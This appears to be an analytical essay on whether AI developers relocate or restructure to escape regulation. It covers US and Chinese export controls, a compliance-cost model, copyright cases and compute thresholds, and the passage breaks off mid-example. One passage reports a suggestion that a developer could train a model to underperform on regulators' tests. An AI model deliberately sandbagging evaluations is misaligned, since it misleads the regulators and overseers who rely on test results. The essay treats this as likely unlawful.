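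The department had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company it needs a licence. Such letters are fairly common for chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two new legal claims behind it: that the model itself is controlled technology, and that remote access to the model is an export.

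The second claim looks especially weak. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would hardly be necessary if the department already had that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. But Anthropic still had to withdraw its models within hours, and a court ruling months later would have helped it little.

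### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request, without an order. When it announced them on 26 June, it offered them only to a small group of partners. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the group at around 20 government-approved organisations. The administration approved customers case by case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026), which relays a report by The Information.

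In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI called the limit a short-term step towards a broader release within weeks and said it shouldn't become the long-term default. Fortune reports that OpenAI describes the arrangement as voluntary. It formally is, but OpenAI agreed to it two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

President Trump had already ordered a framework under which developers could voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before wider release. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but didn't publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, an American developer could face conflicting demands,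 because the European Commission can now require access to models on the EU market.

### How export controls follow technology and people

American export controls apply to several kinds of transfer:

- an export, which sends controlled technology out of the United States;
- a re-export, which sends it from one foreign country to another;
- an in-country transfer, which passes it to a different user or use within a foreign country;
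- a deemed export, which releases it to a foreign national inside the United States.

The letter that ended export controls on Anthropic's models lifted the licence requirement for all of these, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). None of them depends on where the developer is incorporated.

Suppose Halden received a similar order after reincorporating in Singapore but keeping its laboratory in Texas. It would still need a licence to let foreigners use the model. Copying the model's weights to Singapore would be an export. If Halden had copied them before the order, they would still be American technology, and sending them on to Malaysia would be a re-export. Reincorporating could even make matters worse, because the rules generally treat a company organised abroad as a foreign person. Halden's engineers in Texas might therefore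 need a licence to share the technology with their own parent company.

Halden would have a better chance of escaping American control if it trained a new model abroad, with foreign staff and without its American code. But it would probably want American-designed chips, whose use abroad the United States also controls. The government can also extend its controls to some foreign products made with American technology, as it has done with chips. Replacing its staff, code and hardware would amount to building a different company.

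Halden can move a model freely if no control covers it, but a government can impose one without notice, as happened to Anthropic three days after a launch.

### The newest controls in China and the United States

On 16 October 2026 China published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. It would ban the export of 14 and restrict the export of the other 26. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data. They would also cover agents that serve defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any country,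 but the draft came less than six months after the Manus decision.

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China's draft controls cover deploying a model abroad if it contains restricted technology, but not giving foreign users access through an API. In June the US Commerce Department had taken the opposite view, that export controls do cover remote access. Under the Chinese draft, DeepSeek could keep answering foreign users from servers in China, but might need permission to run the same model on servers in Singapore. Some transfers from China have already required advance registration since 16 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

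Under the draft, a company planning to follow Manus to Singapore could need a licence to move its code there, even before any sale, if its technology were on the final list. An ordinary commercial AI agent may not fall under the bans but could still fall under the restrictions.

The American rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, so they did not have to import them.

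Moonshot, the Beijing developer, expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The rule may not cut off all access, since it allows for licences.

Moonshot probably couldn't avoid American chip controls by setting up a subsidiary in Singapore, because since 2023 the controls have depended on where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters. If China adopts its draft restrictions on sending models abroad, a Chinese developer that runs a restricted model in Malaysia could need the Chinese government's permission to send the model there, and the data centre could need the American government's permission for the chips.

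### Britain's approach to Anthropic

The British government saw an opportunity in an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which had designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*, officials drew up proposals for a larger London office and a dual share listing to present to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, when he visited in late May 2026. PYMNTS reports that one person familiar with the discussions called the dual listing aspirational and unlikely.

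By early December there was no public sign of a London listing, and Anthropic had not moved its seat or its headquarters. The British proposals, as reported, didn't ask it to move its seat. A larger London office wouldn't have helped much in June either, because most of its staff would have been foreign nationals and would have lost access to Anthropic's two newest models under the order of 12 June.

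## When does moving to a country with lighter rules pay?

If a developer's home government lets it leave, moving pays when it saves more in compliance costs than the move itself costs. For a frontier developer it usually won't, because the most expensive AI rules depend on where its users are, so the developer still has to comply with them after it moves. Moving is more likely to pay when the expensive rules depend on where the company is incorporated or does its work.

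### A model with three costs

A developer's yearly compliance cost has three parts:

- the seat cost, which depends on where the parent company is incorporated, and includes company filings and shareholder lawsuits;
- the work cost, which depends on where the company trains its models and employs people, and might include payments for copyrighted training data;
- the market cost, which depends on the countries it serves, and includes the testing and documentation that the EU's AI Act requires.

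Moving the seat and the work can save only the first two.

These figures are invented. Halden's seat cost is €2 million a year, its work cost is €3 million and its market cost is €15 million. Relocating would cost it €8 million a year, for example a one-off €30 million for lawyers, taxes and moving staff, spread over five years, plus €2 million a year in higher running costs. If the new country has no rules of its own, moving saves the €5 million in seat and work costs, so Halden loses €3 million a year. Any rules in the new country would add to the loss.

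The table keeps the total at €20 million and the cost of relocation at €8 million, and changes only the split.

| Seat cost | Work cost | Market cost | Saved by moving | Net result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| €0 | €1 million | €19 million | €1 million | Loses €7 million |
| €2 million | €3 million | €15 million | €5 million | Loses €3 million |
| €2 million | €6 million | €12 million | €8 million | Breaks even |
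| €2 million | €10 million | €8 million | €12 million | Gains €4 million |

Moving pays once the seat and work costs together exceed €8 million, or 40 percent of the total. With the original split, it would pay if relocating cost less than €5 million.

Halden could also move only its seat. If that accounts for €1 million of the €8 million cost, moving the seat alone saves €2 million a year, for a net gain of €1 million, even though moving everything loses money. SpaceX's change of legal home from Delaware to Texas, where it already had large operations, fits this pattern. Changing seat is harder across a national border. American tax law, for example, generally still treats a company that reincorporates abroad as American if its old shareholders own at least 80 percent of the new company and it does little business in its new home.

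The work cost could be much larger than in the example. If Texas made Halden wait a year for a licence to train its next model, the delay might cost Halden far more than €20 million, and it could avoid that cost by training elsewhere. Governments should therefore worry more about developers leaving if they restrict training itself than if they ask for documents before a launch.

The model also assumes that Halden pays the market cost after it moves. A developer might instead move its staff and money out of a regulator's reach and ignore the rules. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, describe this kind of choice with game theory. In their model, complying pays a developer only if

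*u* × *x* × *z* > *c*,

where *u* is the punishment for unsafe development, *x* is the share of users who adopt AI, *z* is the share of regulators who enforce the rules, and *c* is the extra cost of complying. In one set of simulations they set the punishment at 1.5 and the cost at 0.5. If every user adopts AI, more than a third of regulators must then enforce the rules before compliance pays.

A French developer with the same costs as Halden would gain €8 million by leaving the EU and ignoring its rules, if it could then expect to pay only €4 million a year in penalties. It would save €15 million by not complying and €5 million on seat and work, but lose €8 million to relocation and €4 million to penalties. It would also be breaking the law, and the calculation leaves out any European business customers who stopped buying from it. Alalawi and colleagues don't model relocation, but they suggest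 that future work could treat groups of countries as islands, with developers moving between them and regulators copying one another.

### Do countries race to the bottom?

Economists have long thought of governments as competitors for people and firms. Charles Tiebout argued in 1956 that people choose between towns by comparing taxes and services, which pushes towns to offer what residents want.

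AI developers encourage countries to compete for them. OpenAI's *Our response to the UK's copyright consultation* (2025) presented the company's proposals as a way to make Britain "the AI capital of Europe". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025), which says that companies decide where to train models based on regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost and ease of compliance. This claim about where companies train models is most believable for copyright.

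Competition for developers can become a race to the bottom, which leaves every country with weaker rules than it wants. Suppose two countries both require safety tests on models trained there. One drops the requirement to attract developers, and the other follows so as not to lose its own. Each ends up with about as many developers as before but no tests, which neither wanted. This happens only if developers can move cheaply and the host country gains enough from their jobs and taxes to outweigh the harm it suffers. AI fits the second condition fairly well, because much of the harm from a dangerous model could fall on other countries.

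In 1974, the legal scholar William Cary accused Delaware of using its company law to attract companies by favouring their managers over shareholders. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a company whose legal home let managers cheat them, so states had reason to offer good law. Winter's reply doesn't apply well to AI safety, because investors have much less reason to lower the price of a share for a risk to strangers than for a risk to themselves.

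According to the opposite theory, large markets raise standards. Its best-known version is the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules to other countries. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a global company as complying with the strictest rules it faces, then lobbying other governments to adopt them so that its competitors must also pay to comply. It also predicts that developing countries will choose between the European, Chinese and Indian approaches based mostly on the cost of adopting each. It presents these as general mechanisms and doesn't test them on AI developers.

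A country that relaxes its company law or its limits on training gives developers a reason to move there. If it relaxes a rule on selling to its residents, developers can benefit without moving.

### Rules that follow the user

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) uses this difference to address regulatory flight, in which companies move to places with lighter rules. It suggests regulating which models people in a country can use. People are unlikely to emigrate to get a different chatbot, and companies want to sell to them where they are, so a developer that moved would face the same rules as before. In the three-part model, this turns seat and work costs into market costs.

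Several of the paper's contributors worked at AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They call the approach "promising" and list regulatory flight among the uncertainties in their proposals. The paper also considers licences for developing frontier models as well as for deploying them. A development licence would depend on where the work happens, so it could cause the flight that the access rules are meant to prevent.

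Rules on access are also weak in some cases:

- **Open weights.** A developer that publishes a model's weights from a lightly regulated country, and earns nothing from the people who download them, loses little if their government bans the model.
- **Models used only internally.** A company might use its best model to do research or trade shares and never offer it to anyone. A rule about what users can access wouldn't apply, though California's and New York's rules on internal use might.
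- **Small markets.** If Halden earned €4 million a year in a small country and complying there cost €15 million, it would leave. A small country that wants strict rules would have to copy a larger market's rules, so that developers could reuse work they had already done.

Rules on access also give less protection to people who aren't users. For example, a rule about which models Germans may use doesn't protect a German hospital from criminals abroad who use a foreign model to attack it.

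### What developers threatened and what they did

In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the coming AI Act, according to a Reuters report that Abiri cites. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The company stayed and signed the EU's Code of Practice in 2025. The threat may still have helped OpenAI. Time reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied the EU not to treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default, and the final Act does not treat them that way.

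That June, more than 150 executives, from companies including Siemens and Airbus, warned in an open letter that the draft Act could drive innovative companies out of Europe. Siemens and Airbus still have their headquarters there, but that is weak evidence of how frontier developers would behave, because both companies buy AI and build on it more than they develop frontier models.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of frontier models, telling the bill's author that it could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so nobody can know whether they would have left. A year later he signed the lighter SB 53, and about a month after that OpenAI promised the state's attorney general that it would keep its headquarters in California. The Wall Street Journal had reported in September 2025 that OpenAI's executives had discussed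 leaving because of opposition to the company's restructuring. OpenAI denied that it planned to leave.

Abiri quotes Anthropic's 2025 warning to the White House that American developers "may be forced to relocate overseas", but Anthropic was writing about energy supply, not regulation. Anthropic's proposed remedy did include removing regulatory barriers to building, which would reduce the work cost.

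A company loses almost nothing by threatening to leave, and the threat may get it a weaker law. Governments often respond by changing the law, so it is rarely clear whether the company would have left. No leading American developer has moved its parent company abroad to avoid AI regulation. Manus moved from China to Singapore, but access to American capital is at least as likely a reason as Chinese AI rules.

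Surveys find more interest in moving, mostly among smaller companies. In December 2022 appliedAI, a Munich organisation that promotes the use of AI in business, published a survey of 113 AI start-ups in the EU. Sixteen percent were considering either giving up AI development or leaving the EU because of the AI Act. That figure covers both groups, so the share considering a move could be much smaller. The Act was also still a draft when the start-ups responded, and a worrying answer might have helped to change it.

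Tech Nation, a British network for technology founders, told a parliamentary committee that 43 percent of UK founders in its survey were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad. Abiri reports this figure without the number of people surveyed. The survey is poor evidence about AI rules because the founders came from across the technology sector, and Tech Nation's evidence also pointed to a shortage of investment for growing companies. Founders who consider moving may also decide to stay. A start-up with ten employees and no data centre can relocate for much less money than OpenAI can, so AI rules could drive away small companies without causing any frontier developer to move.

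### Token sales after an American crackdown

A study of cryptocurrency offers better evidence about what companies do when enforcement tightens. In July 2017 the US Securities and Exchange Commission concluded that digital tokens sold by the DAO, an investment fund run by software, were securities. Its reasoning could apply to many other token sales, in which start-ups raise money by selling tokens to the public. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (Sharma, Bhatt and Giri, 2026) examines where token sales took place before and after this announcement.

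They counted token sales each month in eight regions of the world from 2014 to 2021, which gave 768 observations. They then compared the change in Europe with the change in the other regions over the same months, so that a worldwide boom wouldn't look like a move to Europe. Their counts work out as follows:

| | Monthly average before | Monthly average after | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
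| Europe | 2.6 | 18.7 | 16.1 |
| Each other region, on average | 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

The study's main estimate is the difference between the two increases, about 13.9 token sales a month. The 95 percent range is wide, from roughly 1 to 27. Without Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Estonia, Malta, Cyprus and Gibraltar, which were popular with cryptocurrency companies, the estimate fell to 5.7.

The headline number makes the shift look larger than it was, because Europe started with many more token sales than the average region. Europe's share of the world total rose from 43 to 50 percent. If its sales had grown at the same rate as everyone else's, it would have had about 14 a month, so only four or five of the extra monthly sales reflect faster growth. The effect remained statistically significant when Sharma and colleagues used models better suited to proportional growth.

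It is also unclear how many of these sales would otherwise have taken place in the United States. As a check, the study repeated its calculation for each of the other regions. North America's estimate was about +1.3, so its monthly sales increased slightly more than the average elsewhere. The figures show no large shift of sales out of the region, though sales there might have increased even more without the crackdown.

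Sharma and colleagues don't claim to have proved that the American announcement caused the shift. They had only eight regions to compare, and other changes in the market or in European rules could explain the timing. They also assigned each token sale to the country where the issuer was registered, if they knew that country, so a start-up could count as Swiss while its programmers worked in California.

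The study of token sales is more useful as evidence about moving a company's legal seat than about moving a laboratory. Someone planning a token sale could register a company in Switzerland, hire a few advisers and sell online, so relocation cost very little, whereas a frontier developer has thousands of employees and long leases on data centres. Even the token sellers couldn't escape American law by registering in Europe if they kept selling to Americans.

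### OpenAI's warning and Abiri's reply

OpenAI (2025) warned the White House in March 2025 that China could benefit from "regulatory arbitrage" created by American states' AI laws, because these are "easier to enforce with domestic AI companies than PRC-based companies". On this view, Chinese developers gain without moving, because they avoid costs that their American competitors pay. Abiri misreads this as a warning that AI development will move to places with little oversight.

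OpenAI wanted Congress to exempt companies that joined a voluntary federal partnership from state rules on the security of frontier models. It pointed to 781 AI bills that states had already proposed that year. It made a similar argument about copyright, saying that Chinese developers probably already had the same training data and were unlikely to respect other countries' limits on its use.

OpenAI is right that enforcement is uneven, because an American state would have as much trouble collecting a fine from a developer in Hangzhou as European regulators had with Clearview. But OpenAI's submission included no estimate of what the state laws would cost. If they cost a large developer tens of millions of dollars a year, that is small compared with what it spends on training and running its models. Exempting American companies would also lift the rules from the developers against which states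 can most easily enforce them.

Abiri attacks the broader belief that countries must give up safety rules to win the AI race, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". His main points about cost are:

- China has rules too. Its regulators held back the chatbot of Baidu, a Chinese technology company, for about six months while they assessed its security.
- Europe's technology companies lag behind America's mostly because of shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets. Here he relies on the legal scholar Anu Bradford.
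- Good regulation can speed companies up. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox", in which companies test new products under supervision. It cut the average time to authorisation by 40 percent, and participants became about 50 percent more likely to raise capital.

The point about Europe is the most relevant to relocation, because a company that moves for capital or staff would do so even if the AI rules were the same everywhere. The sandbox is weaker evidence. It gives selected companies extra help from a regulator, so it doesn't show that ordinary safety duties are cheap. Abiri's own account of China is mixed, since he also describes how the government relaxed its draft rules on generative AI in 2023 and quotes a scholar who calls its approach lenient.

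Abiri accepts that badly designed rules can be expensive. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, an American banking law that he says raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest. He makes a good case that regulation needn't ruin an industry. But a rule that is good for an industry as a whole can still give one company a reason to leave, if leaving lets it avoid the cost and keep its customers.

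### Making relocation pay less

A government can reduce the gain from moving by making a rule about work a condition of selling in its market. The AI Act does this with its duty to have a copyright policy, which a recital applies wherever the provider trained the model. If Halden's €3 million work cost became a market cost, moving would save it only €2 million. But higher market costs give developers more reason to stay out of the market, so only a large market can add many such conditions.

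Governments can also put duties on the companies that rent out computing power. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud providers identify their largest AI customers, record how much computing power those customers use, check some of what they report and cut them off if they break the rules. Providers already have much of the necessary information from billing and monitoring their machines. If the United States imposed these duties on American cloud providers, a developer that moved to Singapore but kept renting from one of them would remain visible to regulators.

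A developer could try to hide a large training run by splitting it among providers. Heim and colleagues think this would be hard if the reporting threshold were set just above the size of current models. The next generation usually needs about ten times as much computing power, so the developer would have to find more than ten providers with enough capacity and avoid detection by all of them.

The proposal works less well for developers that own their data centres, such as Google and Meta, because they would be reporting on themselves. A provider with a large investment in its customer may also be reluctant to examine that customer closely. Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower protection and direct inspections in such cases. Their plan built on an executive order by President Biden calling for cloud providers to report large training runs by foreign customers. President Trump revoked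 the order in January 2025.

Duties on cloud providers in only one country could themselves drive developers elsewhere, since developers can use distant data centres over the internet. Heim and colleagues therefore want countries to agree on common standards. If Halden moved to a country with the same rules on companies and training, it would save nothing and the move would still cost it €8 million a year.

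Their model for such an agreement is the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that sets standards against money laundering. Countries that fall short of them risk losing easy access to the American banking system. Similarly, the United States and its allies could sell advanced AI chips only to countries that supervise large-scale computing. A developer that moved to a country outside the agreement would have trouble getting the chips to train its next model.

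Heim and colleagues see several problems with this. Most governments want to stop money laundering, but they disagree about how dangerous AI is, and some may offer light rules to attract investment, much as Ireland did with low corporate tax. Restricting chip sales would also cost American chipmakers business, and the threat works only while the United States and its allies make the best chips. They call for research into how readily AI companies would move to avoid oversight.

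## How can a developer reduce its obligations without moving?

A developer can change which duties apply to it without moving its seat or staff, by choosing where it trains a model, how much computing power it uses and how it releases the model. For a frontier developer, these choices usually reduce its obligations less than they seem to. Training outside Europe makes a European copyright claim over the training hard to win, but the law of the place where the developer trains still applies. A developer can also keep a model just below a computing threshold, but the European Commission can still put the model in the stricter class.

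### Scope, exemptions and categories

Yew and colleagues use "avoision" for conduct that keeps to the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. They sort the possible tactics by how much of the AI Act a company escapes.

- **Staying out of scope.** A recruitment firm runs an AI system in Canada. A recruiter there reads the system's ranking of German applicants and sends only her own shortlist to Germany. The firm argues that Germany received a human decision, so nobody used the system's output in the EU.
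- **Fitting an exemption.** A developer releases a model as open source and sheds some of its paperwork, but the model needs such expensive hardware that hardly anyone else can run it.
- **Landing in a lighter category.** A developer keeps a model's training just under the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk, or publishes only the test results that make the model look ordinary.

They also suggest that a developer might train a model to underperform on tests, and compare this to the software Volkswagen used to cheat emissions tests. That example doesn't fit their definition well, because Volkswagen broke the law. A provider that gave the AI Office results from a deliberately weakened model would risk a fine for supplying misleading information.

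Most of Yew and colleagues' precedents come from other industries. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research. Chrysler designed a 2001 car so that it counted as a light truck under American environmental rules, which were looser for trucks. The closest precedent is a lawsuit under Illinois's biometric privacy law, in which Google argued that the law didn't apply because the relevant conduct took place on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case because Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from Illinois.

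Developers' conduct since the paper appeared is hard to classify. Meta's Llama 4 licence, which withholds the multimodal models from companies based in the EU, looks like an attempt to stay out of scope, but Meta also gave up those users. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open model from August 2025, falls in a category with lighter obligations. OpenAI reported that training it took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which at typical efficiency is about 3 × 10^24 operations, well below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. There is no sign that OpenAI chose the model's size to stay below the threshold, and a small model is also cheaper to run.

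Frontier developers may have little reason to go to this trouble to avoid paperwork. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models, a small sum for OpenAI or Google. Training data involves far larger sums. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle American authors' claims over pirated books.

### Why the place of training matters for copyright

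An author has a separate copyright in each country, under that country's law. International treaties mainly require countries to protect one another's authors. When an author sues over copying, the court normally applies the law of the country where the copying happened.

Training a model involves a lot of copying. The developer downloads works, stores and cleans them, and runs them through the model. If Halden does all of this in Texas, American copyright law governs the copying, even of a novel by a writer in Lyon.

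To benefit from another country's copyright law, a developer has to move the whole process there, including data collection. The location of its seat makes no difference. If Halden's Dublin staff collected and cleaned the books on Irish servers and sent them to a data centre in Texas only for the final training run, Halden would still have made copies in Ireland.

### What the AI Act asks of models trained abroad

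EU copyright law lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of text and data to find patterns. Most lawyers expect this exception to cover at least part of AI training. Rights holders can opt out by reserving their rights, for example with a machine-readable notice on a website.

Under Article 53 of the AI Act, a provider's copyright policy must respect those opt-outs. According to Recital 106, this duty applies "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the copying took place. The stated aim is to stop providers from gaining an advantage in the EU market by applying lower copyright standards elsewhere.

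This fits awkwardly with copyright law. Quintais (2025) explains in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* that copyright regulates training under the law of the place where it occurs, while the AI Act regulates any model available to users in the EU and tries to reach training elsewhere. According to MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025), he thinks the recital adds more confusion than clarity.

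Suppose Halden's crawler, running in Texas, copies a French newspaper that has opted out. There are two ways to read Halden's duty:

- On the narrow reading, Halden needs a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and that law doesn't govern copying in Texas. Halden can ignore the notice.
- On the broad reading, Article 53 specifically mentions opt-outs, and the recital says that the place of copying doesn't matter. Halden must respect the notice wherever its crawler runs.

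The broad reading fits the recital's purpose much better, since the recital would have almost no effect under the narrow one. But the broad reading rests partly on a recital, and the EU's Court of Justice has not settled the question.

Even the broad reading wouldn't give the newspaper a copyright claim. The Commission could fine Halden for breaching the AI Act, but none of that money would go to the newspaper. So training in Texas can protect Halden from European rights holders, but not from the European regulator.

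### Getty Images v Stability AI

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the English company that developed the image generator Stable Diffusion, in London. Getty alleged that Stability had copied millions of its photographs to train the model. According to the High Court's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Getty accepted that there was no evidence of any training in the United Kingdom and dropped the claim shortly before closing submissions. Stability, which had used cloud computing from Amazon Web Services, avoided English copyright law on training while keeping its seat in England.

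Getty's second argument could have closed this gap. Under UK law, an imported article can be an "infringing copy" if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion, whose weights people in the UK could download, was such a copy. If that were right, a developer could train a model lawfully abroad and still infringe copyright by distributing it in the UK.

The court rejected the argument in November 2025. It held that the model "has never consisted of or contained a copy" of Getty's works, according to the law firm Sidley's *The UK's First Copyright vs. AI Decision*. Using copies to make something doesn't turn the result into a copy. The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes that AI companies can therefore train abroad, beyond the reach of UK copyright law.

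That conclusion depends on an appeal. In December 2025 the High Court judge in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025) let Getty appeal her reading of "infringing copy", the meaning of which no court had considered for an AI model. Her order also recorded that Getty had abandoned its training claims, so that nobody could later suggest she had decided them. The law firm Pinsent Masons previewed the Court of Appeal hearing in *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026).

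A win for Getty would greatly reduce the value of training abroad for developers that offer their models for download in Britain. It might matter less to a developer like Halden, which keeps its model on a server in Texas and sends British users only the answers, because Halden could argue that it had imported nothing.

### GEMA v OpenAI

A week after the Getty judgment, a Munich court reached a different conclusion about what a model contains. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT reproduced much of the lyrics in response to simple prompts.

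The court held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that storing them in a model's weights counts as copying. It accepted that the text-and-data-mining exception can cover copies that a developer makes while preparing training data, but not copies that stay in the finished model. It also held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. The judgment was open to appeal.

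The English and German rulings conflict less than they appear to. Getty didn't argue that Stable Diffusion stored its photographs, while GEMA could show that a chatbot reproduced its members' song lyrics. A court could accept both results and ask in each case whether the model has memorised the work.

The German approach is more worrying for a developer that trains abroad. If the weights contain a copy of a song, putting them on a server in Frankfurt makes another copy in Germany, wherever the training took place. A developer can reduce this risk by filtering answers and by removing duplicates from its training data, which makes memorisation less likely.

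### Like Company v Google

The first generative AI case before the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) came from Hungary. A publisher of several news websites, Like Company, sued Google Ireland over the chatbot Gemini. It alleges that Google trained the models behind Gemini on its articles and that the chatbot reproduced them between June 2023 and May 2024, according to the CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). The Hungarian court referred four questions to the CJEU in April 2025, two of them about training.

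On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, the Court's adviser in the case, recommended that it decline to answer the two training questions. Szpunar (2026) argues in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that nothing supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and that the publishers' right covers the "online use" of a press publication, which doesn't include training.

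He discusses training anyway, including whether EU law can protect works against training outside the EU, but warns that some of these views are provisional. He treats training as involving copying. He also finds that the general conditions for copyright exceptions, such as the ban on unreasonable harm to rights holders, don't call for a narrower reading of the text-and-data-mining exception, which suggests he would let the exception cover training.

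The other two questions concern how Gemini fetches web pages while it answers a user. Szpunar thinks this can infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances, and that EU law can regulate it without applying outside the EU's territory. Google couldn't avoid that problem by training elsewhere, because the copying happens each time a user asks about the news.

The Court was still deliberating after the opinion, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*. The Court often follows its advocates general but doesn't have to. If it follows Szpunar here, it will leave open whether EU copyright law can apply to training outside the EU.

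### The exceptions in Japan and Singapore

Japan and Singapore permit commercial training more broadly than the EU does. Japan's exception is Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act, in force since 2019, and Singapore's is section 244 of its Copyright Act 2021.

| | EU | Japan | Singapore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covers commercial developers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rights holders can opt out | Yes | No | No, and a contract can't override the exception |
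| Developer needs lawful access | Yes | Not expressly | Yes |
| Main limit | Works whose owners have opted out | Uses meant to let people enjoy the work, or that unreasonably harm its owner | Copies serve only for analysis, and the developer must not knowingly use pirated sources |

Japan's exception is broader as written but less predictable. It rests on the idea that a computer analysing a novel doesn't enjoy it as a reader would. In 2024 guidance, the Agency for Cultural Affairs said the exception doesn't cover training aimed at reproducing the creative expression in particular works, such as one illustrator's drawings. Copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis could also be excluded as unreasonable harm to the owner.

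Singapore's conditions are more specific. The exception doesn't cover a developer that gets around a newspaper's paywall, because it requires lawful access. A developer that relies on the exception also can't share its copies, except to check results or for joint research. But if Halden can lawfully read an article in Singapore, the publisher can't use its terms of use to forbid data analysis, whereas a European publisher could opt out.

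### What a developer gains by training elsewhere

Training outside Europe gives a developer a good defence against European claims about the training itself. Halden already has that defence because it trains in Texas, so a move to Japan or Singapore would mainly protect it from American law.

That protection could be valuable because American law has no specific exception for training and relies on fair use, which courts judge case by case. In 2025 two federal judges in California ruled that Anthropic's and Meta's use of books to train their models was fair use, though Anthropic still faced liability for its library of pirated copies. In September 2026 a US appeals court upheld a ruling against Ross Intelligence, an AI company that had copied protected material to build its training data, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training*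 (2026). Ross had copied the material from Thomson Reuters to build a competing legal research tool, so the ruling may not apply to a general chatbot.

A clear exception in Singapore would spare Halden some of this uncertainty, but it has gaps. Halden would remain liable for copies it had already made in Texas. It would still need lawful sources, so Singapore's exception wouldn't clearly have covered the pirated books that cost Anthropic $1.5 billion. If the model memorised songs, Halden could face claims for offering it in Germany, and perhaps elsewhere. The AI Act's copyright duty would also still apply if Halden sold the model in the EU.

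Choosing where to train therefore mostly helps a developer that is about to build a new dataset from works it can lawfully access, in a country whose courts might forbid copying them. A start-up in London can rent servers abroad cheaply and gain a large legal advantage, because the UK's own exception covers only non-commercial research. An American developer with data centres at home and years of collected data would gain much less, and energy supply and access to chips will probably matter more to its decision.

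### Staying just below a computing threshold

The EU's threshold for systemic risk is 10^25 training operations. California's SB 53 applies above 10^26, the same figure President Biden used in his 2023 executive order on AI (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). Legislators based these thresholds on computing power because it is easy to measure and used to be a fair guide to what a model could do.

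Suppose Halden designs a model to stay under the EU's training compute threshold of 10^25 operations. The model has 100 billion active parameters, and Halden trains it on 16 trillion tokens. Training compute is usually estimated as six times parameters times tokens, which gives 9.6 × 10^24 operations, 4 percent below the threshold.

Halden can easily exceed the threshold by accident. Recital 111 of the Act counts all the computing used to improve a model before deployment, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. If Halden then uses 5 × 10^23 operations to teach the model to reason, the total reaches 1.01 × 10^25, just over the threshold.

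Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output, gives Halden much more room. Yew and colleagues list it among the ways to avoid the threshold. Say that Halden has a large model with 400 billion active parameters, which took 4.8 × 10^25 operations to train:

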